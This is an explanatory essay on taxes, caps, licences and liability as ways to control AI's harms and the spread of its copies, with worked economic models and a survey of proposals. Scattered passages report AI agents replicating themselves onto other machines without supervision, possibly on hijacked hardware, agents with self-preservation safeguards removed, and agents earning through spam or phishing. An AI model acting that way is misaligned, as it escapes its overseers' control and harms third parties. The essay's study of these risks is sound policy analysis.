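# Taxes, Caps, Licences and Liability for Controlling the Harms and Spread of AI

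## Externalities, policy instruments and how AI systems multiply

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people who neither make nor use them. A data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills, criminals can use a chatbot to write code that locks a hospital's records, and some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control. AI systems are also unusually easy to copy, because anyone who has the file that training produces can duplicate it for almost nothing. Economists have long studied activities that harm outsiders, and governments have four main instruments for restraining them: taxes, caps, licences and liability. People disagree about whether a well-chosen tax could sufficiently limit the harm and copying of AI, or whether governments need the other instruments too.

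### Externalities and Pigou's tax

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. Pollution is the usual example. As Helbling explains in *Externalities* (2017), an introduction for the International Monetary Fund, a polluter weighs its own costs and profits but not its neighbours' medical bills or the losses to local tourism, so it produces too much. A firm's research also benefits others, who use the resulting knowledge without paying, so firms do too little of it.

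The classic analysis of externalities is Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Pigou considered cases where person A, while providing a paid service to B, incidentally helps or harms other people, and it is impractical to charge those who gain or obtain compensation for those who lose. For example, factory smoke dirties a town's washing, or rabbits from a shooting estate overrun the farm next door. A and B cannot fix this by changing their contract, because the people harmed are not party to it. Pigou concluded that the state could correct this by taxing harmful activities and giving "bounties" (subsidies) to helpful ones, and cited the special taxes that most countries put on alcohol as an example. Economists now call a tax equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others a Pigouvian tax.

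Suppose, for example, that firms put AI systems into service one deployment at a time, starting with the most valuable. The q-th deployment is worth 100 − q to the people who use it, so the first is worth 99 and the fiftieth 50. Each costs its provider 20 and causes 30 in harm to outsiders.

Firms add deployments until the value of another one, 100 − q, falls to their cost of 20, which happens at 80 deployments. If they also had to count the harm of 30 per deployment, they would stop at 50, where 100 − q = 20 + 30. A tax of 30 per deployment raises their own cost to 50, so they stop at 50 deployments. Without the tax, each deployment after the fiftieth costs society more than it is worth, by an amount that grows from zero at the fiftieth to 30 at the eightieth. The total loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 30 × 30 = 450.

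| | No tax, 80 deployments | Tax of 30, 50 deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to providers and users | 3,200 | 1,250 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 1,500 |
| Harm to outsiders | −2,400 | −1,500 |
| Total | 800 | 1,250 |

The tax leaves 1,500 of harm in place, because the fifty deployments that cause it are worth more than they cost, even counting the harm. The tax also does not compensate anyone by itself. Faivre and Cen point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the revenue can go to unrelated spending unless the law reserves it for the people harmed. They also note that firms may pass the tax on to customers. That is partly how a corrective tax is meant to work, because higher prices reduce demand for the harmful activity.

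### Coase's reply

Forty years after Pigou, the economist Ronald Coase objected that this way of thinking starts from the wrong question. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) discusses a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Stopping the machinery spares the doctor but harms the confectioner, so the choice is between more doctoring and more confectionery, and the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

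Coase then argued that the two parties may be able to settle the matter themselves. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, keeping that steer costs the rancher $3 more. If it does not, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and a rancher who keeps it forgoes that money. The third steer costs the rancher $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size, though the law determines who pays whom.

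The same reasoning applies to the tax example. A provider gains only 29 from the fifty-first deployment, while outsiders lose 30. If the two sides could bargain at no cost, the outsiders would pay the provider not to make that deployment or any later one, and the number would fall to 50 without a tax. Bargaining can also lead to remedies that a simple duty to pay for damage would not produce. Coase imagined a piece of land that earns the farmer $2 a year and on which the cattle do $3 of damage. A farmer who collects full compensation will go on planting it. Both do better if the rancher instead pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave it bare.

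This depends on bargaining being cheap, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". The parties have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Where smoke affects a vast number of people, those costs can exceed the gain, and Coase accepted that direct regulation might then work better. He added that regulators also make mistakes and cost money, and that doing nothing is sometimes best. According to Helbling, property rights must also be clear, and neither side can be uncertain about the facts or know much more than the other.

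Some of the harms of AI come close to meeting these conditions. A data centre and the town that hosts it can easily identify each other, and a meter can measure how much water the centre uses. The essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* describes how quickly bargaining becomes harder as harms spread. A noisy bakery can placate its neighbours with free bread, but it cannot negotiate with every resident of a city whose air it pollutes. A city or national government can step in there, but no government can do the same for pollution that covers the globe, and catastrophic risk from AI is global, delayed and disputed. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, presents the extreme case. The people with most at stake in human survival are mostly not yet born, so they cannot bargain, buy insurance or sue. Coase's reply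 is therefore strongest for the local harms of AI and has little force for the worst ones.

### The four instruments

Where bargaining fails, governments can choose among four instruments or combine them.

- A **tax** charges for each unit of an activity and leaves people free to decide how much of it they still want. For AI, the unit could be electricity, computing time or tokens, the fragments of text in which providers measure a model's output.
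- A **cap** is a legal limit on the total amount of an activity, or on how fast it may grow. The government can divide the total into tradable permits, each a right to a share of the capped activity, which its holder may sell.
- A **licence** is official permission that someone must obtain before beginning an activity, and that the authority can withdraw.
- **Liability** makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, usually through the courts. Under strict liability the duty to pay holds whether or not the person was careless.

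Pigou supported direct limits as well as taxes. He thought every town needed an authority with the power to limit how much could be built in an area and how tall houses could be, because separate decisions would never produce a well-planned town.

In the example, any of the four instruments could reduce the number of deployments to 50. Under a cap of 50 with tradable permits, a permit would sell for 30, because the last deployment is worth 50 and costs 20 to provide. Under strict liability, each provider would owe 30 to the victims instead of the treasury. A licensing authority could approve the 50 most valuable deployments and refuse the rest. The instruments give the same result because the example assumes that the government knows the harm, every deployment has an owner who can pay, and nobody can deploy from a place the rules do not reach. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for AI,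 so the choice of instrument matters.

### Why copying is cheap and running is not

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, adjusted during training until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once the weights exist, copying them takes only storage and a network connection, as with any large file.

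However, a stored file of weights produces nothing until a computer runs it. Each piece of output requires its own long series of calculations with the weights. These calculations take compute, the processing power used to train or run AI systems, which requires chips and electricity. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) divides the cost of an AI system into a fixed cost of development and a variable cost that rises with the size of the model and the amount of use. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) likewise treats training as a one-time investment and running the model as a continuing expense.

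It is therefore useful to distinguish the file from a copy, which is one running instance of a system. Only a copy can do useful work, and most of the harms at issue come from that work. In the example, the provider's cost of 20 is mainly the cost of running copies. The money for training has already been spent, so it does not affect whether a fifty-first deployment is worthwhile. People disagree about whether running costs alone limit the spread of AI enough.

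### Three ways in which AI multiplies

Most copies today probably exist because a company sells access to them. The developer keeps the weights on its own or rented machines, runs as many copies as customers will pay for, and charges by the token, which a tax authority could treat like any ordinary business's sales. The developer knows how much it is selling and can withdraw the service.

Other copies come from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, using figures from 2025, counts more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish such files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says open weights have large benefits for research and for users with few resources. It also warns that a developer cannot recall them, that users can remove their safeguards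 more easily, and that people can run them where nobody is monitoring. Every copy still has an operator, but there may be a great many operators, and the developer has no list of them.

Finally, a system might copy itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent placing a complete working replica of itself, including its weights, code and the software it needs to run, on other machines without human supervision. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes tests in which this has already happened, though each replica needs its own compute. If a replica ran on a hijacked machine, the machine's owner would unknowingly pay for its electricity, and there might be nobody to tax, license or sue.

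### Which harms are externalities

Only some of the harms people complain of from AI are grounds for a corrective tax. Economists call an effect that reaches people only through market prices a pecuniary externality. In the simplest case, it moves wealth from some people to others without wasting any. For example, when newcomers bid up house prices in a village, young people who want to buy there are worse off, but the extra money goes to the villagers who sell.

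*Displaced work* is mostly of this kind. Pigou dealt with the same complaint about canal companies that lost trade to railways and gasworks that lost it to electric light. When prices fall, customers gain what the old producers lose, so it would be a mistake to count the loss as a social cost of the new method. The same goes for a translator who loses commissions to cheaper software. Faivre and Cen agree that replacing labour with AI is not in itself an externality, but they see wider effects that may be. Governments lose payroll taxes and pay out more in support, and the firm that automates bears neither cost. Pigou's argument is also weaker for workers than for companies, because workers can rarely insure themselves against losing their trade. On balance, the case for helping displaced workers looks more like one for redistribution than for a Pigouvian tax, with the burden on public budgets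 as the main exception.

*Local energy and water costs* are only partly externalities. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a bill increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. They regard such increases as strong signs of an externality. That seems too broad, because the part of the increase that comes from buyers competing for the same electricity is a price effect. But utilities also build capacity for data centres that may not use it, and regulators may let them recover the cost from all customers. Households then pay a cost that the data centre caused and did not cover, which is a true externality. Ohio's regulator has addressed this by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. Carbon emissions, depleted water sources and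 falling water pressure are clearer externalities.

*Misuse* is a true externality whenever the victim is a third party. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that criminal groups and state-linked attackers are using general-purpose AI, and describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The developer earns revenue from a more capable model, while the victims pay for the break-in and for better defences afterwards.

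Whether an *accident* creates an externality depends on who is harmed. A company that buys a coding assistant and receives faulty code can negotiate a lower price or change supplier. But if the code exposes the medical records of people who never dealt with the developer, their loss is external.

The report defines *loss of control* as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This is an externality on the largest scale, since the harm would fall on everyone, including later generations. Leigh argues in a lecture for the Australian Treasury that incentives favour capability over safety even before anything goes wrong. A firm keeps much of what it earns from a more capable system, but the benefits of its spending on safety go largely to others, including its rivals.

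## The case that running costs limit the spread of AI

The simplest policy is to add no instrument, because running costs already limit the spread of AI. Weights are cheap to copy but expensive to run, so an owner will eventually switch off a copy that cannot cover its running costs.

Running costs have advantages over a law as a limit on the spread of AI. They require no inspectors or legal definition of AI, and they apply to an anonymous operator abroad as much as to a large company at home. They also rise when copies spread quickly, because demand for chips and electricity pushes up prices. If running costs keep the number of copies low enough, a government may do best not to intervene, as Coase thought was sometimes the case. However, they don't limit a copy that runs on stolen compute, because someone else pays for it.

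### The break-even model

Suppose n copies of a system sell similar work, and each copy earns 1,000/√n dollars a day and costs $10 a day to run. Each copy earns less as their number grows, because buyers pay for the most valuable work first and offer less for the rest. Each earns $100 a day when there are 100 copies and $20 when there are 2,500.

People add copies as long as another one earns more than it costs to run. At a running cost of $10, they stop when 1,000/√n = 10, which is at n = 10,000 copies. If the running cost halves to $5, they stop at 40,000 copies. For any running cost c, they stop at n = (1,000/c)², so a tenfold fall in cost allows a hundred times as many copies.

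How much a lower cost increases the number of copies depends on how quickly earnings per copy fall as that number grows. If each copy earned 100,000/n dollars instead, halving the cost would only double the number, from 10,000 to 20,000. If earnings did not fall at all, nothing in the model would stop the spread.

Harm to other people appears nowhere in this condition, which compares only what a copy earns with what it costs its owner. Suppose each copy also does $10 of harm a day to outsiders. The spread still stops at 10,000 copies, or at 40,000 after the cost halves. If the price of the work equals what the last copy's work is worth to buyers, the work of all n copies together is worth 2,000√n dollars a day, and the daily accounts look like this:

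| | Running cost $10 | Running cost $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Value of the work | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Running costs | −$100,000 | −$200,000 |
| Harm to outsiders | −$100,000 | −$400,000 |
| Total | $0 | −$200,000 |

When running costs are $10, the harm cancels the whole gain. At $5, society loses $200,000 a day, even though every copy earns its owner at least what it costs to run. If owners had to count the harm, they would stop at 2,500 copies when running costs are $10, and society would gain $50,000 a day. At $5 they would stop at about 4,400 copies, and the gain would rise to about $67,000. Cheaper compute therefore makes society better off if owners count the harm and, in this example, worse off if they do not. Running costs do limit the number of copies, but they would set the right limit only by luck. A tax would work by adding the $10 of harm from each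 copy to its owner's costs.

### How fast running costs are falling

The limit set by running costs also loosens as those costs fall. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured what it cost to run AI models on standard tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token, then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time. Among the models that offered the best value, that cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and more competition. The fall was steepest for the most capable models. On the science test, the cost of a score in the top band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band.

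The median list price of a million tokens has also dropped, from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or roughly fourfold a year, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). That figure is less useful here, because it mixes models of different ability and newer models often need more tokens for the same task.

In the break-even model, a five- to tenfold fall in cost would raise the number of copies 25- to 100-fold in a year. This is almost certainly too high, because when an ability becomes cheaper for everyone, buyers stop paying the old price and earnings fall along with costs. The costs of a copy that has to match the best systems to find work may not fall at all. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the leading models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because those models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

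Running costs therefore limit the spread of the newest systems more than that of older ones. But many harms require only a fixed level of ability. A model that could write a convincing scam email in 2025 can still write one, now at a much lower cost to its operator.

### Agents that have to pay their own way

Some developers have built the break-even condition into their software. Automaton, launched by Sigil Wen in February 2026, gives an AI agent a cryptocurrency wallet from which it pays for servers and language model use. The documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, states, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." As its balance falls, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent that earns enough can rent another server, fund a new wallet, write instructions for a second agent and leave it to run.

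There is little evidence that such agents earn enough to cover their running costs. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands of agents were running and used up each $1,000 of server credit within minutes. But Wen was supplying that credit, partly from personal credit cards, and was vague about which ways of making money worked. These figures come from a promoter and measure spending rather than earnings. A few days after the launch, Christopher wrote in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (2026) that nobody had yet verified whether the supporting marketplace for servers worked at scale.

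An older experiment, Spore.fun, used a different test of success. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), each of its agents could produce two offspring once the market value of the agent's own cryptocurrency token passed a threshold. A token's value can rise because speculators like the idea, even if nobody buys the agent's work.

Independent tests have found much weaker results than the promotional claims. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. They removed instructions that discouraged self-preservation, gave the agents a starting balance of $600 and let them look for income. None earned enough to keep running before the money ran out, so the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. The first outside income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent had compiled.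 The researchers attribute the low earnings both to the agents' weakness at finding profitable work on their own and to an internet built for people, where phone checks and sign-up forms keep agents out.

Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a grant application from a developer in Poland, describes a similar result from August 2026. The developer gave an agent 21.5 USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit, and told it to pay for itself. After a month it had made 1.11 USDC, less than half a percent of what it needed to cover its server, which cost an estimated $10 a day. The agent lacked customers, although its work was apparently good. None of its 50 entries for online bounties had been rejected, and it had won first place twice. The developer concedes that one agent run by one person cannot show whether the problem lies with agents in general.

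Payment data also suggest that few AI agents could earn enough to cover their running costs. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) examined x402, the most widely used system for payments by AI agents. Software had sent about $52.7 million through it since May 2025, but roughly half of that was self-payments and other suspicious flows, and most of the rest looked like ordinary automated scripts. Agents seemed to account for only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. If all of that went to other agents with running costs of $10 a day, it would support 17 to 37 of them. The estimate may be low, because Hodge's method counts an agent that repeatedly buys one service at one price as a script, and agents can also earn from people through other channels.

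### The earning loop

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe what would have to change for an agent to escape this dependence. Its expected revenue must cover what it spends on a model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Once it has saved more than the price of another server, it can install a copy on one, and that copy can also earn and reproduce. The group survives if it starts new copies faster than anyone shuts old ones down. Qu and colleagues expect the first such agents to share their profits with their developers, which would give people a reason to release them.

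They agree that no agent had yet closed this loop. As one example of income, they cite a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, with no account of what it cost to run. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. In its original results, from 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work only 2.5% of the time, though newer models may do better.

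Better work does not guarantee a profit, because an agent still has to find customers and manage its money. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had AI agents operate simulated online shops, and ten of 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. Two failed on day 17, before they had received any revenue, because customers' payments took weeks to reach the bank account. Even so, the failures of self-funding agents in mid-2026 are weak evidence about how such agents will do in 2027. As Qu and colleagues point out, an agent can survive without being good at everything. It needs only one narrow trade that pays, and it can cover its running costs from savings between jobs.

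An agent could also earn its running costs dishonestly. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may earn more from spam, phishing or other illicit work than from legal work. In the break-even model, a copy that steals $15 a day and costs $10 a day to run can keep running. Running costs then remove a harmless copy that nobody will pay for, but not a copy that steals enough to cover them.

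### Servers that buy their own hosting

The most detailed experiment in self-funded copying uses fixed rules instead of a language model. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, designed servers that distribute freely licensed videos and hold their own Bitcoin. Every twelve hours each server checks how many days of rent it can afford:

- With less than two days of rent left, it sends its remaining money to the richest other server it can find and lets its own lease expire.
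- With less than 30 days left, it buys more time.
- If it could pay for a new server and still keep a reserve of about 90 days, it rents one, installs its software there and passes on 40% of its remaining Bitcoin.

Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the real software against a replica of the Bitcoin network and a mock hosting market, so the servers neither earned nor spent real money. In the first run, the original server started with €10,000 and had no income. It grew into a group of 33 within 25 days, and the last server expired on day 153. Each server's rent was €3.27 a day, so the money could buy about 3,060 days of server time, however many servers shared it. This is what we would expect if running costs limit the spread of AI.

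In the second run, the experimenters gave the servers an income of ten times the rent, partly because about half of the payments failed to arrive. They suspended this income whenever the group reached 60 servers, because their workstation could not handle many more. The group survived for all 510 simulated days, mostly with 40 to 80 members, and had 268 births and 190 deaths. The run shows that self-funded copying works mechanically when money is plentiful, but it provides no evidence that customers would supply the money. The storage also cost about ten times the commercial rate.

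### When a copy outlives its money

An unprofitable copy stops only if nobody else pays for it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) notes that anyone can restart such an agent after its wallet is empty by sending it more money. The OpenLife agents kept running on an allowance, and Automaton's software includes a command for its creator to add funds.

Copies can also support one another. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) describes simulated worlds in which six agents earned energy by solving security puzzles and spent energy each day to stay active. In the main experiment, agents without enough energy for the next daily charge received 34 transfers from others. After 32 transfers the recipient had enough, and after 30 it was still active once the charge fell due. When copies share income, the break-even condition applies to the group's total income and costs, so a few profitable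 copies can cover the costs of many unprofitable ones. A hobbyist, a criminal group or a government might also cover those costs, for reasons unrelated to the copies' earnings.

### Hanson on copied workers

If copying is legal and profitable, the break-even condition also determines wages. The economist Robin Hanson worked this out in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which imagines that engineers learn to model individual human brains on computers before they can build human-level AI by other means. Each such "upload" could do a person's job, and anyone with the hardware could copy it.

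Hanson's argument rests on supply and demand. As long as a copied worker earns more than it costs to run, someone gains by making another, and the extra supply pushes the wage down. Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage for each job falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus a share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to get two productive workers to compete for the job. That share shrinks as the number of trained copies grows. A copy that can no longer earn this much faces erasure, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*.

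Thomas Malthus applied this theory to humans, arguing that populations grow until people earn only enough to survive. An Econlib review of the same book calls the theory a colossal failure for humans over the past few centuries, but accepts that it would work for minds that people can copy like software.

Hanson does not see this as a reason to prevent copying. In the break-even model, halving the running cost from $10 to $5 also halves each copy's daily earnings, but it doubles the value of all the work, after running costs, from $100,000 to $200,000 a day. Hanson argues that total wealth should likewise rise across the economy, so everyone could do better if society accepted uploads (or at worst taxed them, as *If Uploads Come First* adds) instead of trying to delay or segregate them.

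Human workers would have to compete at the same low wage, though perhaps not at first. In the growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers initially take over only the few jobs they do best, which makes human labour more productive and raises wages. Once computers can do most jobs, they can replace people faster than they help them, and wages fall. As with the translator's lost commissions, most of what workers lose goes to someone else. Everyone could do better, but this isn't guaranteed. People who own shares or computers would gain automatically, while those who live on wages would depend on a government to pass some of the gain on to them.

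### Bostrom and Shulman on regulating reproduction

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman consider the same prospect of fast, cheap copying and conclude that society will have to regulate it. They offer their arguments tentatively and give three main reasons.

The first is voting. If a company or party can mass-produce minds that reliably support its cause, and each of them gets a vote, whoever can afford the most copies will win elections. To prevent this, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or control how many voters people can create.

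The second is the social safety net. A guaranteed income for everyone is affordable only if the population grows slowly, and in the break-even model it would let AI copies spread further. If the state paid each copy $5 a day, a copy would need to earn only $5 more to cover its running cost of $10, so the spread would stop at 40,000 copies instead of 10,000. If the state paid $10, every copy would cover its costs without earning anything, and running costs would no longer limit the spread.

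A government could avoid both problems by denying copies votes and benefits. Bostrom and Shulman accept that the law may need to treat copies differently, for example by limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. But they think that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. If copies did have the status of people, permanently excluding them would risk creating the abused underclass that Bostrom and Shulman want to prevent.

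Their third reason is the welfare of the copies themselves. Human parents usually care how their children's lives go, whereas a firm or state that creates digital minds for profit may not. Consent would be a poor safeguard, because employers could pick one unusually compliant mind and copy it in huge numbers. Hanson expects most uploads to value their lives, even hard or short ones. Bostrom and Shulman reply, in effect, that a mind can be glad to exist and still lead a wretched life, and that people should try not to create such minds. The argument applies only to systems that can fare well or badly, and Bostrom and Shulman say it is not obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to any degree.

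All three reasons reflect a worry about what competition selects for. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution would override the values of governments and voters in favour of whatever reproduces best in the very short run. Two simulations modestly support this. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), new agents inherited slightly altered instructions from existing ones. When the market selected for low token use, the population became cheaper to run but less accurate, and the descendants of a single founder made up 93% of the final agents on average. In Dogariu and Pouwelse's experiment, each new server inherited a slightly altered level of financial caution. The less cautious servers reproduced about 50% faster while they had income, and the more cautious ones survived no better when it stopped, although longer periods without income might have changed that.

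Enforcing limits on the reproduction of digital minds would be intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to govern what happens on any hardware capable of running these minds, including privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest that a digital inspector could examine a machine, report whether it found a crime, and then erase its memory of everything else.

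## Taxing AI for the harm it causes

Supporters of a corrective tax want owners to pay for any harm their AI causes that isn't already included in its running costs, and then to decide for themselves how much AI is still worth running.

The central argument for taxing harm is that firms know more than governments about how to reduce it cheaply. Suppose two providers each cause 30 in harm per deployment, and a filter that prevents it would cost one provider 10 and the other 50. A law requiring the filter would make the second provider spend 50 to prevent 30 in harm. Under a tax of 30 on the harm, the first provider installs the filter, while the second pays the tax or gives up deployments that are no longer worthwhile. The government does not need to know which provider can prevent the harm at lower cost.

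The tax has this effect only if it falls on the harm itself. If the government taxes each deployment instead, a filter saves neither provider any tax, so neither installs one. But nobody can measure most of the harm that AI does. Governments would have to tax something they can count, and the less closely this tax base tracks the harm, the weaker the case for a corrective tax.

Faivre and Cen also make practical arguments for a tax. Firms already file tax returns and governments already audit them, so a tax could start sooner than a new inspectorate. The US Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority, while most other bills need a larger majority in the Senate. The revenue could also fund oversight. The federal budget for 2026 gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI systems for the government, at most $10 million. Tobacco companies already help pay for their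 own regulation through fees to the Food and Drug Administration, and AI companies could do the same.

### Five things to tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from water fees for data centres to a tax on robotaxis. The table compares five of the main tax bases and matches harms to taxes largely as Faivre and Cen do.

| Tax base | Harm it tracks | Who pays | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
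| Tokens sold | Displaced work and other harms that grow with use | Customers, through the provider's prices | Run an open-weight model on one's own machines |
| Compute used | Energy use, and risks from training large models | Developers and others who rent computing time | Build a data centre, unless the tax covers internal use |
| Electricity | Strain on the grid, and emissions | Data-centre operators | Move the data centre |
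| Automated jobs | Lost payroll taxes and lost spending by workers | Employers | Never hire the workers in the first place |
| Profits | No particular harm | The most profitable firms | Report the profits in a low-tax country |

### Tokens and compute

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes that providers pay a percentage of what they bill for tokens as a surcharge. The customer's country would collect the tax, so even a country without AI companies or data centres would receive some revenue. The United States might retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services.

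Tokens are difficult to count fairly. The same sentence produces different numbers of tokens in different models and languages, so Irwin and colleagues want separate rates for different kinds of model. A provider can also split one text into tokens in several valid ways, include hidden reasoning that the customer never sees, or quietly substitute a cheaper model. It could then bill customers for a high count and report a low one to the tax authority. To prevent this, Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running the model should carry out up to three checks:

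1. It compares the reported count with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it applies a standard charge based on average use of that type of model.
3. If that fails too, auditors examine the model and how it generated the text.

Researchers do not yet know how to do the first two reliably, so the scheme would currently depend on the most intrusive check. Some companies both develop models and own the data centres that run them. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to these companies, which would then be auditing themselves. Taxing a percentage of the customer's bill seems to avoid part of the difficulty, because an authority can then check invoices, as it does for a sales tax.

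Invoices do not help when a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because it sells no tokens and might not use a cloud provider. Irwin and colleagues consider this problem unsolved and suggest researching international registries of advanced chips.

Faivre and Cen point out that a token tax also fails to cover the training of new models. A tax on computing time would cover both training and use. If it applied only to purchased computing time, large firms could avoid it by building their own data centres, so it would have to cover internal use as well.

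Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing compute because tokens better track the value of the work. If a developer finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the calculations, a compute tax falls by half, even though the output replaces just as much human work. This is a good argument if the concern is displaced work, but a tax meant to address electricity use should fall, because the model now uses less electricity.

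For irreversible harms, such as the release of a dangerous model without safeguards, Faivre and Cen favour taxing an earlier stage, close to development. But a tax that starts at a certain model size gives firms a reason to keep their models just below that size. A tax on all training would discourage small companies from adapting existing models to their own needs.

### Automated jobs

Pigou would have treated most job losses as a price effect rather than a social cost. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that layoffs also harm other firms, because workers who lose income buy less. Suppose ten identical firms pay workers $100 per task, and AI can do a task for $30. Displaced workers replace 30% of their lost income and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so each automated task costs the industry $35 in sales. The firm that automates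 saves $70 on the task and loses only a tenth of those sales, or $3.50, while its nine rivals lose the other $31.50.

Suppose also that the extra cost of fitting AI to a task rises steadily from zero for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Each firm then automates 66.5% of its tasks, stopping when this cost reaches the $66.50 it gains from automating a task. All ten firms would earn more if each stopped at 35%, but a firm that did so alone would lose profit. A tax of $31.50 per automated task would make them all stop at 35%.

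In this model, a universal basic income or a tax on capital income would not reduce automation, because neither changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. A voluntary agreement among the firms would fail because each could gain by breaking it.

The result depends on the lost spending not being replaced. In the basic model, the firms' owners buy none of the industry's products, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that some excess automation remains when owners do spend there. The basic model also keeps output fixed, so when spending falls, prices fall and buyers get the same goods for less. The loss calculation counts profits and wages but not this gain to buyers, so part of the harm looks like the kind of transfer that Pigou excluded. The model shows how firms can automate more than is good for their own profits, but it is weaker evidence that society as a whole loses.

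A tax on automated jobs would also be easy to avoid. When a company replaces its clerks with AI, the lost jobs are visible, but a new company that never hired clerks has nobody to lay off. Faivre and Cen add that it is hard to distinguish a tool that replaces workers from one that makes them more productive. South Korea's policy, often called the first robot tax, worked through a tax credit for investment in automation, not a charge for each lost job.

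### Profits, and harms that suit no tax

A profit tax is a poor way to discourage harm because a careless firm that makes a loss pays nothing, while a careful and profitable one may pay a lot. Faivre and Cen still see a use for taxes on unusually high profits when the harms of large models are too widespread to trace to particular uses. Such a tax would at least collect money from the firms that gain most.

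They doubt that a tax is appropriate for some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Charging a company for each violation would imply that it may violate people's rights as long as it pays.

### Changing behaviour or raising money

A tax meant to change behaviour generally needs a different rate from one meant to raise money. In the earlier example, providers make 80 deployments without a tax and 80 − t with a tax of t on each. The revenue is t(80 − t), which is highest at t = 40, however much harm the deployments do. The corrective rate equals the harm each deployment does, whether that is 5 or 70. At a rate of 70, only ten deployments would remain and the tax would raise 700, compared with 1,600 at a rate of 40. A treasury that relied on the money would then have a reason to keep the rate below 70.

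Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider taxes only as a source of revenue. They worry that AI may shrink wages as a share of the economy, because governments depend heavily on taxing wages. As Irwin and colleagues restate the result, taxes on labour can raise at most (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)) of national income, where α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how strongly people reduce their work in response to taxes. If ε is 0.5, this limit falls from about 46% when α is 0.4 to under 10% when α is 0.9.

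Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely more on taxing consumption, including the tokens that people buy for their own use. They would not tax tokens that businesses buy or, at this stage, compute, because taxing either would discourage productive investment. Compute taxes would become appropriate much later, if AI systems used a growing share of the economy's output for purposes that never reached human consumers.

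The exemption for businesses makes sense for raising revenue but would defeat the purpose of a tax on automation. A company that replaces its call centre with AI is a business customer, so it would pay nothing. Irwin and colleagues adopt the same exemption, even though they present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to stop the tax system from favouring AI over workers. They also suggest waiting until AI profits become very large, which would leave any earlier harm untaxed.

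### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia has enacted a tax that Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first in the US tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to July 2028, including for power they generate themselves. The state keeps up to $600 million a year for general spending. After administrative costs, it refunds anything above that to operators in proportion to what each paid.

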